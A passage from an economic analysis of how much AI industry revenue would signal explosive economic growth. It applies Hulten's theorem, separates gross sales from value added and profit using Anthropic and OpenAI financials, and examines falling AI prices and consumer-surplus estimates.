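If AI's price fell only as fast as the price of chips, explosive growth would require AI sales larger than today's world economy. With the 94 percent figure, it would require about $10 trillion in sales. You and Bye mention that amount only as the size of a dramatic new industry.

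The fastest decline is hard to believe as a measure of economic gain. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US GDP would have grown 2 percentage points faster in 2024 and 4 points faster in 2025 if the quality improvements had passed straight into final output. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figures much. They measure quality with benchmark scores. A customer who can buy 16 times as many equally good answers for the same money rarely gets 16 times as much value from them. Halving is a guess, but it gives amounts that seem more sensible.

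### The same theorem with other inputs

Economists apply the theorem more often to the work AI helps with than to AI companies' sales. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises two such calculations with very different results.

Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of US work tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumes that automation cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up somewhat over half of total costs, so he estimates from these figures that productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade.

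Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek instead assumed in 2023 that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive. Such work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so overall productivity would rise by 18 percent, about 25 times as much as in Acemoglu's estimate. Both calculations use the same theorem, but they make different assumptions about how much work AI will improve.

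Even 18 percent over ten years is only about 1.7 points a year, slightly short of the mildest definition. Baily and colleagues add another point a year because more productive researchers would develop new ideas faster. The total would reach the lower end of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues require but fall far short of Cotra's definition. The White House lists estimates of AI's effect on GDP, and the highest for a ten-year period, from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, is 45 percent, or less than 4 points a year.

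The required revenue is smaller after accounting for the investment that follows productivity gains. When productivity rises, companies find it worthwhile to build more offices and machines, which raises output further. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply productivity gains by about 1.5 to allow for this in the long run. With the same multiplier, Cotra's definition would require about $17 trillion of AI revenue instead of $25 trillion, and Davidson's about $27 trillion instead of $40 trillion. The milder definition is about productivity itself, so its amounts don't change.

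### Where the theorem breaks down

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, and halving a price is a large one. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a year on AI bookkeeping and the price halves. Multiplying $50,000 by 0.69 gives an estimated gain of about $34,700, but the firm saves only $25,000, because its AI bill shrinks as the price falls. The next two halvings save it $12,500 and $6,250. However cheap AI becomes, the firm can't save more than its original $50,000 a year unless it finds other uses for AI.

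A whole economy can run into the same limit if AI gets cheaper at some tasks while the rest stay expensive. Imagine that AI has already reached a third of all spending, its price halves every year, and it never learns any new tasks. Suppose also that other inputs are hard to replace, so that each halving leads firms to use only about 1.4 times as much AI relative to everything else. (Economists would call this an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.)

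| Year | Extra output gained that year | AI's share of spending at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 13% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 11% |

Including ordinary growth of 3 percent, the economy would grow by about 26 percent in the first year, just short of Davidson's 30 percent, and more slowly after that. Output could never rise above 2.25 times its normal path, even if AI became free. If firms had to use AI and everything else in fixed proportions, the limit would be 1.5 times. AI revenue of $40 trillion is therefore not enough for lasting explosive growth. AI also has to keep taking over new tasks quickly enough that its share of spending doesn't fall.

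Korinek and McKelvey point out that computer chips remained a modest and fairly stable share of GDP through decades of enormous improvement, because each generation delivered the same performance for much less money. OECD economists lower their forecasts of AI's benefits to account for a related effect. As the products of fast-improving industries get cheaper, slow-improving industries take up more of GDP and hold down average productivity growth.

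This has not happened with AI so far. If the price of AI halved over the past year while revenue tripled, customers bought about six times as much. They probably did so because AI became good enough for new kinds of work, especially programming, as well as because existing uses got cheaper.

The theorem can also overestimate the required revenue. The bookkeeping firm benefited from every price cut because it was already buying AI. Another firm might keep paying a human bookkeeper $50,000 until AI costs $5,000, then switch. It would save $45,000 at once, nine times what it pays the AI company, and the calculation based on AI sales would miss most of that gain. If employers handed half of the world's paid work to AI in this way, at a tenth of the wage, AI companies would receive about $3 trillion in revenue and employers would save about $28 trillion, nearly a quarter of world GDP. Output would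 rise by that much only if everyone who lost a job found equally productive work. They would be very unlikely to do so within a year, but a rush to adopt AI after a long delay could still produce very fast growth at fairly low revenue.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson notes that annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. AI that could replace human workers and researchers might restore it, because extra output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

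Many models of modern growth give a similar result without relying on long-run history. Normally, adding machines helps less and less, because there are too few workers to run them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, an economy can keep using its output to build more machines, which produce more output. AI's share of the economy doesn't shrink in this case, because AI takes over the tasks that would otherwise hold growth back.

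There is also a good case for scepticism. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that average growth per person would stay below 5 percent until 2100, though the survey didn't tell them about the longer history of growth or ask them to consider advanced AI. A curve fitted to the past 12,000 years of world output goes to infinity by 2047, but *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* notes that the date projected by the underlying model has been moving later for decades.

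Another objection Davidson listed in 2021 was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. That objection is weaker now, because AI revenue has since tripled every year. But the industry makes up only 0.17 percent of GDP, so its growth is still weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even and warned against high confidence, partly because the models are being applied far outside the conditions economists have observed.

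How fast could an automated economy grow? The models disagree even when they assume that AI can do everything.

| Model | Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024 | full automation within 20 years | about 18% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | full automation; growth approaches that of computing power | 20–30% |
| GATE, 2025 | default settings, by 2035 | 30% |
| Robin Hanson, 2001 | AI can do all human tasks | 45% |

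At 18 percent growth, the economy would take slightly more than four years to double, so Korinek and Suh's main scenario of full automation narrowly misses Cotra's definition. Wages fall by about 85 percent in the same scenario, which would also invalidate any revenue threshold tied to current wages. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) bases its range on the historical pace of improvement in computing, and says that energy shortages could lower it or scientific breakthroughs could raise it.

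GATE, which Erdil and others built at Epoch AI, is the most relevant model for revenue because it includes investment. According to Cunningham, growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks, and yearly investment in computing may pass 10 percent of world GDP, or about $12 trillion today. Private investors would spend that much every year only if they expected AI companies to earn at least as much, so the model also implies revenue well above $10 trillion.

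GATE's dates deserve less trust because the model assumes that a single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit. This planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, while the five companies that build most AI infrastructure actually spent $381 billion. Erdil, who helped build GATE, said he did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, even though the model predicts this with some reasonable settings.

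### What could hold it back

Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, so new drugs would arrive only about 1.7 times as fast. A far more intelligent AI would make no further difference unless it could also shorten the trials.

The economist Benjamin Jones has examined limits of this sort in research and development. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises his finding that even with unlimited AI intelligence, innovation would have to wait for physical experiments, for regulators and for people to adopt new products. AI that covers many tasks would therefore help more than AI that excels at a few. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an earlier model of automation by Aghion, Benjamin Jones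 and Charles Jones, in which the effect on growth depends on how easily AI can substitute for other inputs, on bottlenecks, and on how an economy produces new ideas.

There is a little evidence that such limits already matter. Bontadini and colleagues find that AI's falling price alone would suggest wide adoption, but the evidence is less clear once they consider how companies respond to prices. Those responses are consistent with an economy in which firms haven't yet reorganised their work around AI, or in which AI mostly speeds up tasks that weren't holding production back. They also find that software producers, which make up only about 6 percent of the US economy outside farming, contributed more than 40 percent of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity.

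The main disagreement is about how long the bottlenecks will last. A permanent bottleneck would cap growth, as in the table above, but the cap would disappear if AI and robots eventually ran the drug trials too. Pascual Restrepo, another economist whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, separates essential work from accessory work. In his model, people might keep some accessory jobs, but labour's share of income still approaches zero. Whether growth can accelerate therefore depends on whether the jobs left for people are essential to the rest of the economy, not on how many there are.

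The effect of chips and the internet was limited by what people could do with them. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may be different because it might replace the people. Its price would then be set against wages instead of against last year's AI, and might stop falling so fast. Revenue would become a better guide to output, because falling prices would no longer offset the growth in AI companies' capacity.

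Neither side can settle this with today's data, since AI doesn't yet do most of the tasks in any large industry. Forecasters could still track both AI's price and its share of GDP. If the price keeps falling fast and the share keeps rising, AI is probably moving into new tasks quickly enough to avoid the slowdown in the example. A stable share would suggest that AI was following the same pattern as chips.

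### When AI adds a normal year's growth

A simpler way to connect revenue with growth needs no estimate of AI's price. The world economy normally grows by $3.6 trillion a year. If AI companies added that much revenue in one year, and all of it was new output, growth would double to about 6 percent.

You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic are less than four years away from this mark, but don't specify whether they mean the companies' total revenue or the amount added in a year. Their estimate holds either way if the companies' combined revenue triples every year from $105 billion in August 2026. Total revenue would reach $3.6 trillion after 3.2 years, and the yearly increase would reach that amount after 3.6 years, when total revenue would be $5.4 trillion.

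Added revenue is a better measure to compare with economic growth than total revenue, because an industry that stays the same size adds nothing to growth. The whole generative AI market reaches the threshold sooner than the two companies alone because it starts from $200 billion.

| Condition | If revenue triples every year | At the autumn's pace (2.4-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue equals a normal year's growth | July 2029, at $3.6 trillion | March 2030, at $3.6 trillion |
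| Added revenue equals a normal year's growth | late 2029, at $5.4 trillion | late 2030, at $6.2 trillion |
| Added revenue lifts growth from 3 to 30 percent | late 2031, at $49 trillion | spring 2033, at $56 trillion |

(The amounts use today's world GDP throughout.)

The $5.4 trillion needed for an extra 3 points of growth is close to the $5 trillion from Hulten's theorem only by coincidence, because the two methods measure different things. When revenue triples, two-thirds of it is new, and 0.67 is close to the 0.69 that Hulten's theorem uses for a halving of prices. If revenue levelled off at $5.4 trillion, the revenue-based method would show no further contribution to growth, while Hulten's theorem would still show one for as long as AI kept getting cheaper.

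Some AI revenue only replaces other spending, though, and customers may gain more than they pay. The date is best read as when AI revenue becomes large enough to double world growth, if most of that revenue is new.

### Which proposed threshold comes closest

Hulten's theorem can also be used to convert the proposed thresholds into growth rates. The table assumes that AI's price halves every year and that the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3 percent.

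| Proposed threshold | Share of world GDP | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion-dollar industry ($1 trillion) | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Repayment of data centres ($2.4–3.0 trillion) | 2.0–2.5% | 4.4–4.8% |
| One year's growth of the world economy ($3.6 trillion) | 3% | 5.2% |
| A new industry with dramatic effects ($10 trillion) | 8% | 9% |
| Pay for all remote work ($20 trillion) | 17% | 16% |
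| The world's wage bill ($60 trillion) | 50% | 46% |

The revenue threshold that best matches the milder definition is one year's growth of the world economy, or $3.6 trillion. At that level, AI would add about 2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, just enough to triple it from 1 percent. A $1 trillion threshold is too low unless AI's benefits grow much faster than a yearly halving of its price implies. Bontadini and colleagues project about $1.9 trillion of revenue from AI software and services in 2035, after removing overlaps. That would add roughly 1.1 points a year, so their base case falls short of even the milder definition.

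Erdil's $20 trillion for remote work comes closest to the stricter definitions. It falls between the $25 trillion that Cotra's definition requires and the $17 trillion that is enough once companies invest in response to higher productivity. Davidson's $27–40 trillion and the $31 trillion implied by Karnofsky's wage test fall between Erdil's threshold and the world's total wage bill.

Erdil's threshold also has the advantage of being based on a broad range of work, which matters in the growth models. Its weakness is that it omits physical work such as building, transport and care, which are obvious candidates for bottlenecks.

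## Gross revenue, profit and value added

Hulten's theorem justifies dividing an industry's sales by GDP, but most other comparisons between AI revenue and the economy use the same ratio without such a justification. GDP is a sum of value added, and a firm's value added can be much smaller than its sales. A forecast that AI will reach $1 trillion a year could refer to what customers spend, what all the firms involved sell, or what AI companies keep after paying their suppliers.

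### One payment, four firms

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI app. The app company pays $60 of that to a model developer, the developer pays $40 to a cloud company, and the cloud company buys $20 of chips. For simplicity, the chip maker buys nothing from anyone.

| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
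| Cloud company | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Chip maker | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Total | $220 | $120 | $100 |

The customer's $100 equals the four firms' combined value added, so either figure gives the size of the whole chain. Summed sales are 2.2 times as large and depend on how many firms the money passes through. If the developer bought the app company, summed sales would drop to $160, although the customer would get the same app at the same price.

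If every amount in the chain tripled each year, combined sales would pass $1 trillion about nine months before customers' spending did, and the developer's value added would pass it about a year and a half after customers' spending.

In the United States, the sales of all firms total nearly twice GDP. An industry could therefore have sales equal to GDP and still produce only part of what the country makes. If AI companies had $120 trillion in revenue but spent half of it on electricity, buildings and chips from other industries, their value added would equal half of today's world GDP.

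The effect on GDP also depends on who the customer is. Suppose a law firm buys the $100 of AI and keeps charging its clients the same fees. The four firms' value added rises by $100 and the law firm's falls by $100, so GDP stays the same. GDP rises only if the law firm serves more clients, or if people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Most of its sales therefore raise GDP only through what customers do with the AI.

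Statisticians count chips as investment because chips are equipment that lasts for years. They would add the $20 of chips to GDP in the year the cloud company bought them, bringing the total to $120.

### Gross and net booking

Two companies can also report different revenue for the same kind of sale. Anthropic's revenue includes the cloud platforms' cut, while OpenAI's leaves it out for some sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on which firm controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business could reasonably choose differently.

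Booking only its own share of cloud sales would make little difference to Anthropic's revenue. According to 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, the company sold $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's platforms in 2025, or 47 percent of its revenue, and paid them about $351 million in fees. The fees were 16 percent of cloud sales and 7.7 percent of all revenue, which fits the 6–10 percent that a person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios. If fees are still about the same share of revenue, subtracting them would cut Anthropic's October run rate from $81 billion to about $75 billion. With revenue tripling every year, that would delay reaching any threshold by less than a month.

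The adjustment may be larger for OpenAI, which keeps about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through a cloud partner, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If that is right, the disputed $20 billion difference between OpenAI's two reported run rates implies that customers pay $25 billion a year for its models through such partners, of which OpenAI books $5 billion. The two companies' combined revenue would then be about $125 billion if both booked only their share, or $151 billion if both booked the full price. The choice of accounting method changes the date when revenue reaches a threshold by about two months.

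The full price is the better figure for a threshold about what customers are willing to pay. Value added is the same whether or not revenue includes the platform's cut, because value added excludes that cut.

### Totals that count different firms

Adding up an industry's sales makes a much bigger difference. Exponential View removed payments between AI firms to reach its estimate of $175 billion for June 2026. The financial data company S&P Global instead adds up "AI-exposed" sales at 58 listed American companies and expects $1.354 trillion for 2026, nearly eight times as much (Otto, 2026, *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update*).

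The two totals hardly measure the same industry. S&P's covers chips, memory, servers and cloud computing, so it can count the same chip when Nvidia sells it, when Dell sells a server containing it, and when a cloud company rents out that server. But it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when S&P compiled it. It also seems to include a lot of non-AI computing, since it came to $468 billion in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Otto warns that the figures are a proxy and that companies don't report AI sales separately.

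| What the total counts | Amount per year | When it passes $1 trillion at its recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed sales of 58 US companies | $1.354 trillion | already passed |
| Nvidia's sales | $463 billion | late 2027 |
| Customers' spending on generative AI | $200 billion | May 2028 |

A larger count of AI revenue can take longer to reach a distant threshold if it grows more slowly. S&P's count has grown by about 42 percent a year since 2023, and at that rate it would match today's world GDP in 2039. The smaller generative AI market would reach that level in 2032 if it kept tripling every year.

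Nvidia now sells about $232 of chips and other equipment for every $100 that customers spend on generative AI, compared with $20 of chips in the earlier example. Its buyers can afford this because they use the chips for years and pay for them partly with money from other businesses, borrowing and investors. If the equipment lasted four years, one year's purchases would still cost $58 a year for every $100 that customers now spend on generative AI, not counting electricity or staff.

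### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing makes it possible to estimate its value added. Computing power is by far Anthropic's largest purchase from other firms. The table uses revenue and operating results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Computing costs are from the research firm Sacra.

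| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Left after computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion | –$0.6 billion |

(The computing costs for the first two quarters follow from the nine-month total and the second quarter's ratio of costs to revenue.)

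Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, but the amount left after paying for computing grew by only about 18 percent. More of the money went to suppliers because the company had to buy about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power to serve customers and train new models. A forecaster who followed revenue alone would have underestimated the slowdown in value added, which came closer to a stall.

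The $7.1 billion still overstates value added somewhat, because Anthropic buys more than computing power. Cloud platforms' fees alone were probably about $1.3 billion. Walmart's yearly sales are about 10 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter sales, but the ratio falls to about 6 after subtracting the goods Walmart resells and the computing power Anthropic buys.

A company's value added also depends on what it owns. Nolan reports that Anthropic is developing its own infrastructure to replace some of its short-term computing power. If Anthropic owned computers that it now rents, its value added would rise and the cloud companies' would fall, though customers might notice no difference. The combined value added of the supply chain is therefore a more reliable measure for economic thresholds than one developer's value added.

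### Profit

Profit also subtracts wages and other costs. A lasting profit shows that customers will pay more for a service than it costs to provide. Revenue alone can't show this, because a company can attract customers by selling below cost.

In 2025 the leading developers spent far more than they earned. Anthropic reportedly had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*), and OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Both companies spent more than $2.50 per dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending only $1.03, which is good evidence that customers value its products at close to their full cost, including the cost of developing new ones.

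Profit is a much less useful measure of AI's effect on the economy, partly because it can be measured in several ways. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same period. Most of the net loss came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the accounts record that increase as a loss. Rijo reports that Amazon recorded a gain on its stake in Anthropic that, in one quarter, exceeded what it earned from advertising.

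Even the operating result depends on choices that have little to do with customers. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included about $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without these charges, its operating profit would have been roughly $1.4 billion. Spending on training has a larger effect. If about half of the computing power went to developing new models, as in Amodei's simplified example, Anthropic could have made several billion dollars more that quarter by stopping that development, but it would probably have lost customers to better models later.

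Competition can also keep profit near zero while AI becomes more useful. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, money that stayed with customers. In the four-firm example, if a rival forced the developer to cut its price from $60 to $45, the developer's value added would fall from $20 to $5, even though people would use the same AI for the same work.

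Mobile data traffic has grown more than 1,500-fold in 15 years, yet mobile network operators' share prices have been flat for decades because other companies built the valuable products on top of the networks (Evans, 2026). A profit threshold for these operators would have missed most of the impact of smartphones. A shortage of computing power or a lack of competitors can also produce high profits without any new benefit to customers. A profit test like Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion clause is therefore a poor guide to economic change.

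### Suppliers that finance their customers

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because the money a supplier invests can come back to it as sales.

Suppose the cloud company in the example also buys $10 of shares in the developer, and the developer spends it on more computing power. The cloud company's sales rise to $50 and combined sales to $230, but the customer still pays $100. Circular financing therefore mostly inflates suppliers' sales, which make up most of S&P's total. It would inflate the developer's own revenue only if the supplier, or firms it had financed, also bought AI from the developer.

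Anthropic's growth so far seems to have depended little on investors' money. According to Rijo, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion of that funding in its whole history. Customers had paid for nearly everything else. OpenAI's large operating loss suggests that investors covered much more of its computing bill.

Anthropic's larger danger is its future spending commitments. EconoTimes reports that these had reached $900.9 billion by November, nearly all for computing power and supporting infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would cover the first year but leave little for staff. If sales stopped growing, the company might need new money from investors, perhaps including its suppliers, to keep paying those suppliers.

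### Pilots and replaced software

A run rate also overstates revenue from projects that don't last. If a company spends $1 million in 28 days trying out a coding agent, that adds $13 million to the developer's annualised revenue, even if the company drops the project the following month. Kahn reports that Anthropic's contracts often let customers cut their use with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter.

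Some spending appears to have outpaced its benefits. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring, and its chief operating officer said that specific gains were not always easy to identify. Amazon withdrew an internal leaderboard that had encouraged employees to use more AI. But Salesforce increased its budget tenfold, Evans notes.

Pilots probably don't account for most of the revenue, however. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the twelve months to the end of September, according to EconoTimes, and few companies would spend that much on a trial. The revenue is still somewhat concentrated, since two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of it in 2025, 龙 reports.

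Customers may also keep using AI but cancel other software to pay for it. Investors seem to expect some of this. Otto describes weak share prices at the software companies ServiceNow, Salesforce and Adobe, although share prices don't measure how much spending has moved. The value added of the whole software industry would be a better measure, because a sale that only moved from one software company to another would cancel out.

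### What official statistics can measure

The current US industry classification has no category for AI developers, so their value added is counted under software publishers and computing services. The closest thing to an official estimate is the Federal Reserve economists' finding on model makers' contribution to the software industry's output, but it isn't a yearly series that can be compared with a threshold.

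The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has measured the digital economy, a wider category than AI that includes equipment, software, telecommunications and online services. In 2022 it had sales of about $4.3 trillion and value added of about $2.6 trillion, or 10 percent of GDP. Dividing its sales by GDP would have overstated its share by about two-thirds. A similar account for AI would be useful, but statisticians would first have to decide how much of a cloud company or a chip maker to include.

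Statisticians would also have to decide what a new model is worth. National accounts treat research as investment, so they would add a newly trained model to its developer's output at roughly what it cost to make. Anthropic's official value added could then be well above the $7.1 billion left after computing costs, even though customers had paid nothing extra.

### Which measure suits which threshold

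| Threshold | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for remote work, or for all work | Customers' spending, without double counting | Employers weigh it against wages |
| Faster growth, by Hulten's theorem | Sales to customers outside the AI industry | The theorem uses sales |
| One year's growth of the world economy | Yearly increase in value added | GDP growth is an increase in value added |
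| Most of the world economy | Value added | GDP excludes purchases from other firms |
| Parity with a large company | Value added of both companies | Retailers mostly resell what others make |
| Automated Coder | Leading developer's revenue, booked the same way every year | The method extends a past trend |
| Repayment of data centres | Data centre owners' revenue minus running costs | Investors are repaid from what is left |

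The revenue needed to repay data-centre construction depends on how much of it is left after running costs. The estimate that customers must spend about $950 billion a year to repay construction up to 2026 assumed that half would be left. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid its computing suppliers only 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, and the suppliers had to cover electricity and staff out of that. If those costs took 30 percent of the suppliers' sales, about 41 cents would be left, and customers would have to spend nearly $1.2 trillion a year.

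## Falling prices and unpaid benefits

Sales, value added and profit all measure money. But a dollar buys much more AI than it did a year ago, and about three-quarters of American chatbot users don't have a paid subscription. AI could therefore be doing people a lot more good than its revenue suggests.

### When a price cut shrinks revenue

Revenue is price times quantity. Suppose an AI company sells a million answers a day at 10 cents each and takes in $100,000. It then cuts the price to 1 cent, and customers ask for 8 million answers a day. Revenue falls by a fifth, to $80,000, even though customers use its AI eight times as much. If they had asked for 30 million answers, revenue would have tripled to $300,000.

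growth factor of revenue = growth factor of use ÷ factor by which the price falls

Revenue therefore grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls, which means the elasticity of demand has to be above 1. A fairly small difference in elasticity can decide whether revenue shrinks or grows. After a tenfold price cut, an elasticity of 0.9 makes use grow about eightfold (10^0.9), so revenue falls by about a fifth. An elasticity of 1.5 makes use grow about thirtyfold, so revenue roughly triples.

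AI revenue has kept tripling despite falling prices, partly because the models got better. If the models stopped improving while competition kept pushing prices down, revenue could fall even as use kept rising. A forecaster who watched only revenue might conclude that people were losing interest in AI.

### How fast the price is falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. It finds that this cost fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

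The price in that example fell faster than average partly because the level of performance was new. The cost of reaching a given score fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate of decline also varied by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

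Academic estimates are mostly lower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected more than 21,000 list prices and compared two standard ways to measure inflation. One follows the price of each model from month to month. The other, a hedonic index, estimates what customers would pay for the same capability as new models arrive. If a company keeps selling an old model for $10 and launches one twice as good for $10, the first method shows no change, while the second shows that capability has become cheaper.

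| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given benchmark performance | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) | List prices at constant capability, weighted by use | 71% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | List prices at constant capability | 40% |
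| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Average price that customers pay per token | 17% |
| Zhu, same models over time | List prices of models already on sale | 7% |

The highest estimates apply to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. The lower ones cover the market more broadly, including customers who pay more for a better or more familiar model. The guess used earlier with Hulten's theorem, that prices halve every year, lies between the two middle estimates, so it still seems sensible.

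Zhu's estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95 percent interval is a fall of about 10 to 59 percent a year, and half of the total decline came in two months of 2025 when new models arrived. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The index also excludes discounts for large customers, which could have grown.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. These are prices for a given amount of text, and text from a 2026 model is usually much more useful than text from a 2020 model.

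Benchmarks also leave out some of the cost of real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company also pays for failed attempts, software to check the results, and a person to approve them. The reader expected the cost of a finished, checked task to fall much more slowly. After adjusting for quality, Zhu couldn't establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so they can't refute the 13-fold figure.

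Prices may have fallen in 2025 partly because investors were covering AI companies' losses. But these subsidies can't explain most of a 13-fold annual fall, because by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending only slightly more than it earned.

### Why customers spend more anyway

So far, AI customers have mostly moved to better models and used them for longer tasks. If they kept buying the same AI, cheaper tokens would be a serious threat to the industry. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, September 2026) presented them as a threat.

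Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for AI that summarises contracts. A year later, the same summaries would cost about $77 at Roodman and Bye's rate. But the firm has also started using agents that draft contracts and check them against earlier cases, and its monthly bill is now $3,000. The AI company's revenue from the firm has tripled, and nearly all of it comes from work that AI couldn't do the year before.

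*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the most capable models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models get bigger and reason for longer. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on coding agents is rising rapidly.

According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price customers pay has fallen 17 percent a year because some have moved to cheaper models. Roytburg's worry would become more pressing if many customers decided that last year's AI was good enough.

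A revenue threshold therefore stands for more AI the later the industry reaches it. If revenue triples every year, it will pass $1 trillion in May 2028, at five times today's level. If the price of a given capability halved every year until then, customers would be buying about 14 times as much AI as they do now. At Roodman and Bye's rate, they would be buying more than 200 times as much. (The benefit would grow by much less, since people would use some of the extra AI for things they hardly care about.)

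### What people would want for giving it up

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most users would have paid for something and what they did pay. If a student would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20, the surplus is $30. If the company makes the chatbot free, it loses $20 of revenue and the student's surplus rises to $50.

The best-known estimate of the consumer surplus from generative AI is $97 billion for American users in 2024. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published it in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison with about $7 billion of US revenue that year. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) explains that they multiplied 82 million users by an average value of $98 a month. The total was about 0.33 percent of US GDP.

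For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, with samples that matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person a single question, whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

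The researchers used the share of people who refused each offer to draw a demand curve. The area under the curve gives the average monthly value per user, which they multiplied by 12 and by an outside estimate of the number of users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since added a survey from July 2026.

| Period | Users | Average value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
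|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
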